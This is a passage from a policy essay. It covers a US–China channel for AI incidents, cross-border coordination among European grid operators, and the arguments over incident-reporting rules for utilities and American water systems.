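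The United States and China seem to have agreed that there should be a channel before they agreed what to use it for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A week after the announcement, the United States was still preparing to propose a notification system, according to the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

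The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. The two countries would have a direct channel for serious incidents, and their dialogue should prevent misunderstandings. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen about a week later. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details.

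There is no public record of either country using the channel. China left a similar line unused in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A channel for AI incidents could still be useful if, for example, a Chinese-made model failed in an American control system during a crisis. Beijing could send an early message that the failure was an accident, though Washington would need some way to check. The message would be more believable if the two countries had already exchanged reports on harmless failures, because each would then know what an ordinary report from the other looked like.

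In the battery case, Germany, Italy and Switzerland would get no information from the channel unless one of the two governments chose to share it, even if the model came from China.

### Do grid bodies already coordinate well enough?

Grid operators can argue that they already have the kind of cross-border channels diplomats are trying to build. After the European grid split in 2006, they set up regional centres that check the safety of several countries' networks together, and a shared system that shows each control room the state of neighbouring grids. When the grid split again in January 2021, Swissgrid and the German operator Amprion, which jointly monitor continental Europe's grid frequency, coordinated the response, and the two halves were reconnected in about an hour. In March 2022, operators connected Ukraine and Moldova to the same grid within three weeks of Russia's invasion, though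 they had planned to do so in 2023.

This cooperation works partly because it is narrow. Engineers share measurements they all need, such as frequency and flow, and every operator suffers if the frequency falls. The engineers can act without first determining who is to blame. Contracts can also apply across borders where laws do not, as the Swiss case shows.

In the battery case, these bodies would probably handle the first hour well, but they lack information about software. The regional centres model lines and power stations, and their models may not show that one company controls batteries in three countries, just as the Croatian operator's model left out the coupler in 2021. Operators could fix much of this themselves by requiring battery owners, as a condition of connection, to name whoever can control the battery remotely. Water utilities would find this arrangement harder to copy,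 because most are not physically connected to one another and have no common frequency to monitor.

### The case against more rules

Utilities object that they already have too many overlapping reporting duties. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one cyber incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Ampyx is a consultancy that advises utilities on such rules, but the comments on CISA's proposal contain the same complaint. Filling out forms during an incident takes staff time away from restoring service.

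The battery event would also generate many reports in Europe. If 40 battery companies in Germany and Italy each had to file the three NIS2 reports, the authorities would receive 120 reports about one software mistake, probably none of them from the people who understood it. A single report from the company that made the model would be more useful than all of them.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least on average. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $400 a year for each of 316,244 organisations. A utility that suffers an incident would pay far more than one that does not.

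Rules can also lead companies to focus on satisfying inspectors instead of reducing risk. This is partly why ERCOT has had trouble with cloud computing, since NERC's standards were written for companies that can identify the equipment they are protecting. Detailed rules for machine learning would probably go out of date even faster, because developers change their methods every few months and the EU could not finish its own technical standards in time.

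These are good arguments against another reporting form or a rulebook for one kind of model. Regulators have accepted some of them. The US national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the CIRCIA rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports in November 2025.

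The arguments are much less convincing for American water systems, where the problem is a lack of rules. A requirement to change default passwords and take controllers off the public internet would not become outdated, and it would have blocked the known way into the systems attacked in July. Small towns would need money and technical help to comply. Minnesota's reporting law also suggests that a simple requirement can work, since the state could count more than 30 affected communities within weeks of the attacks.
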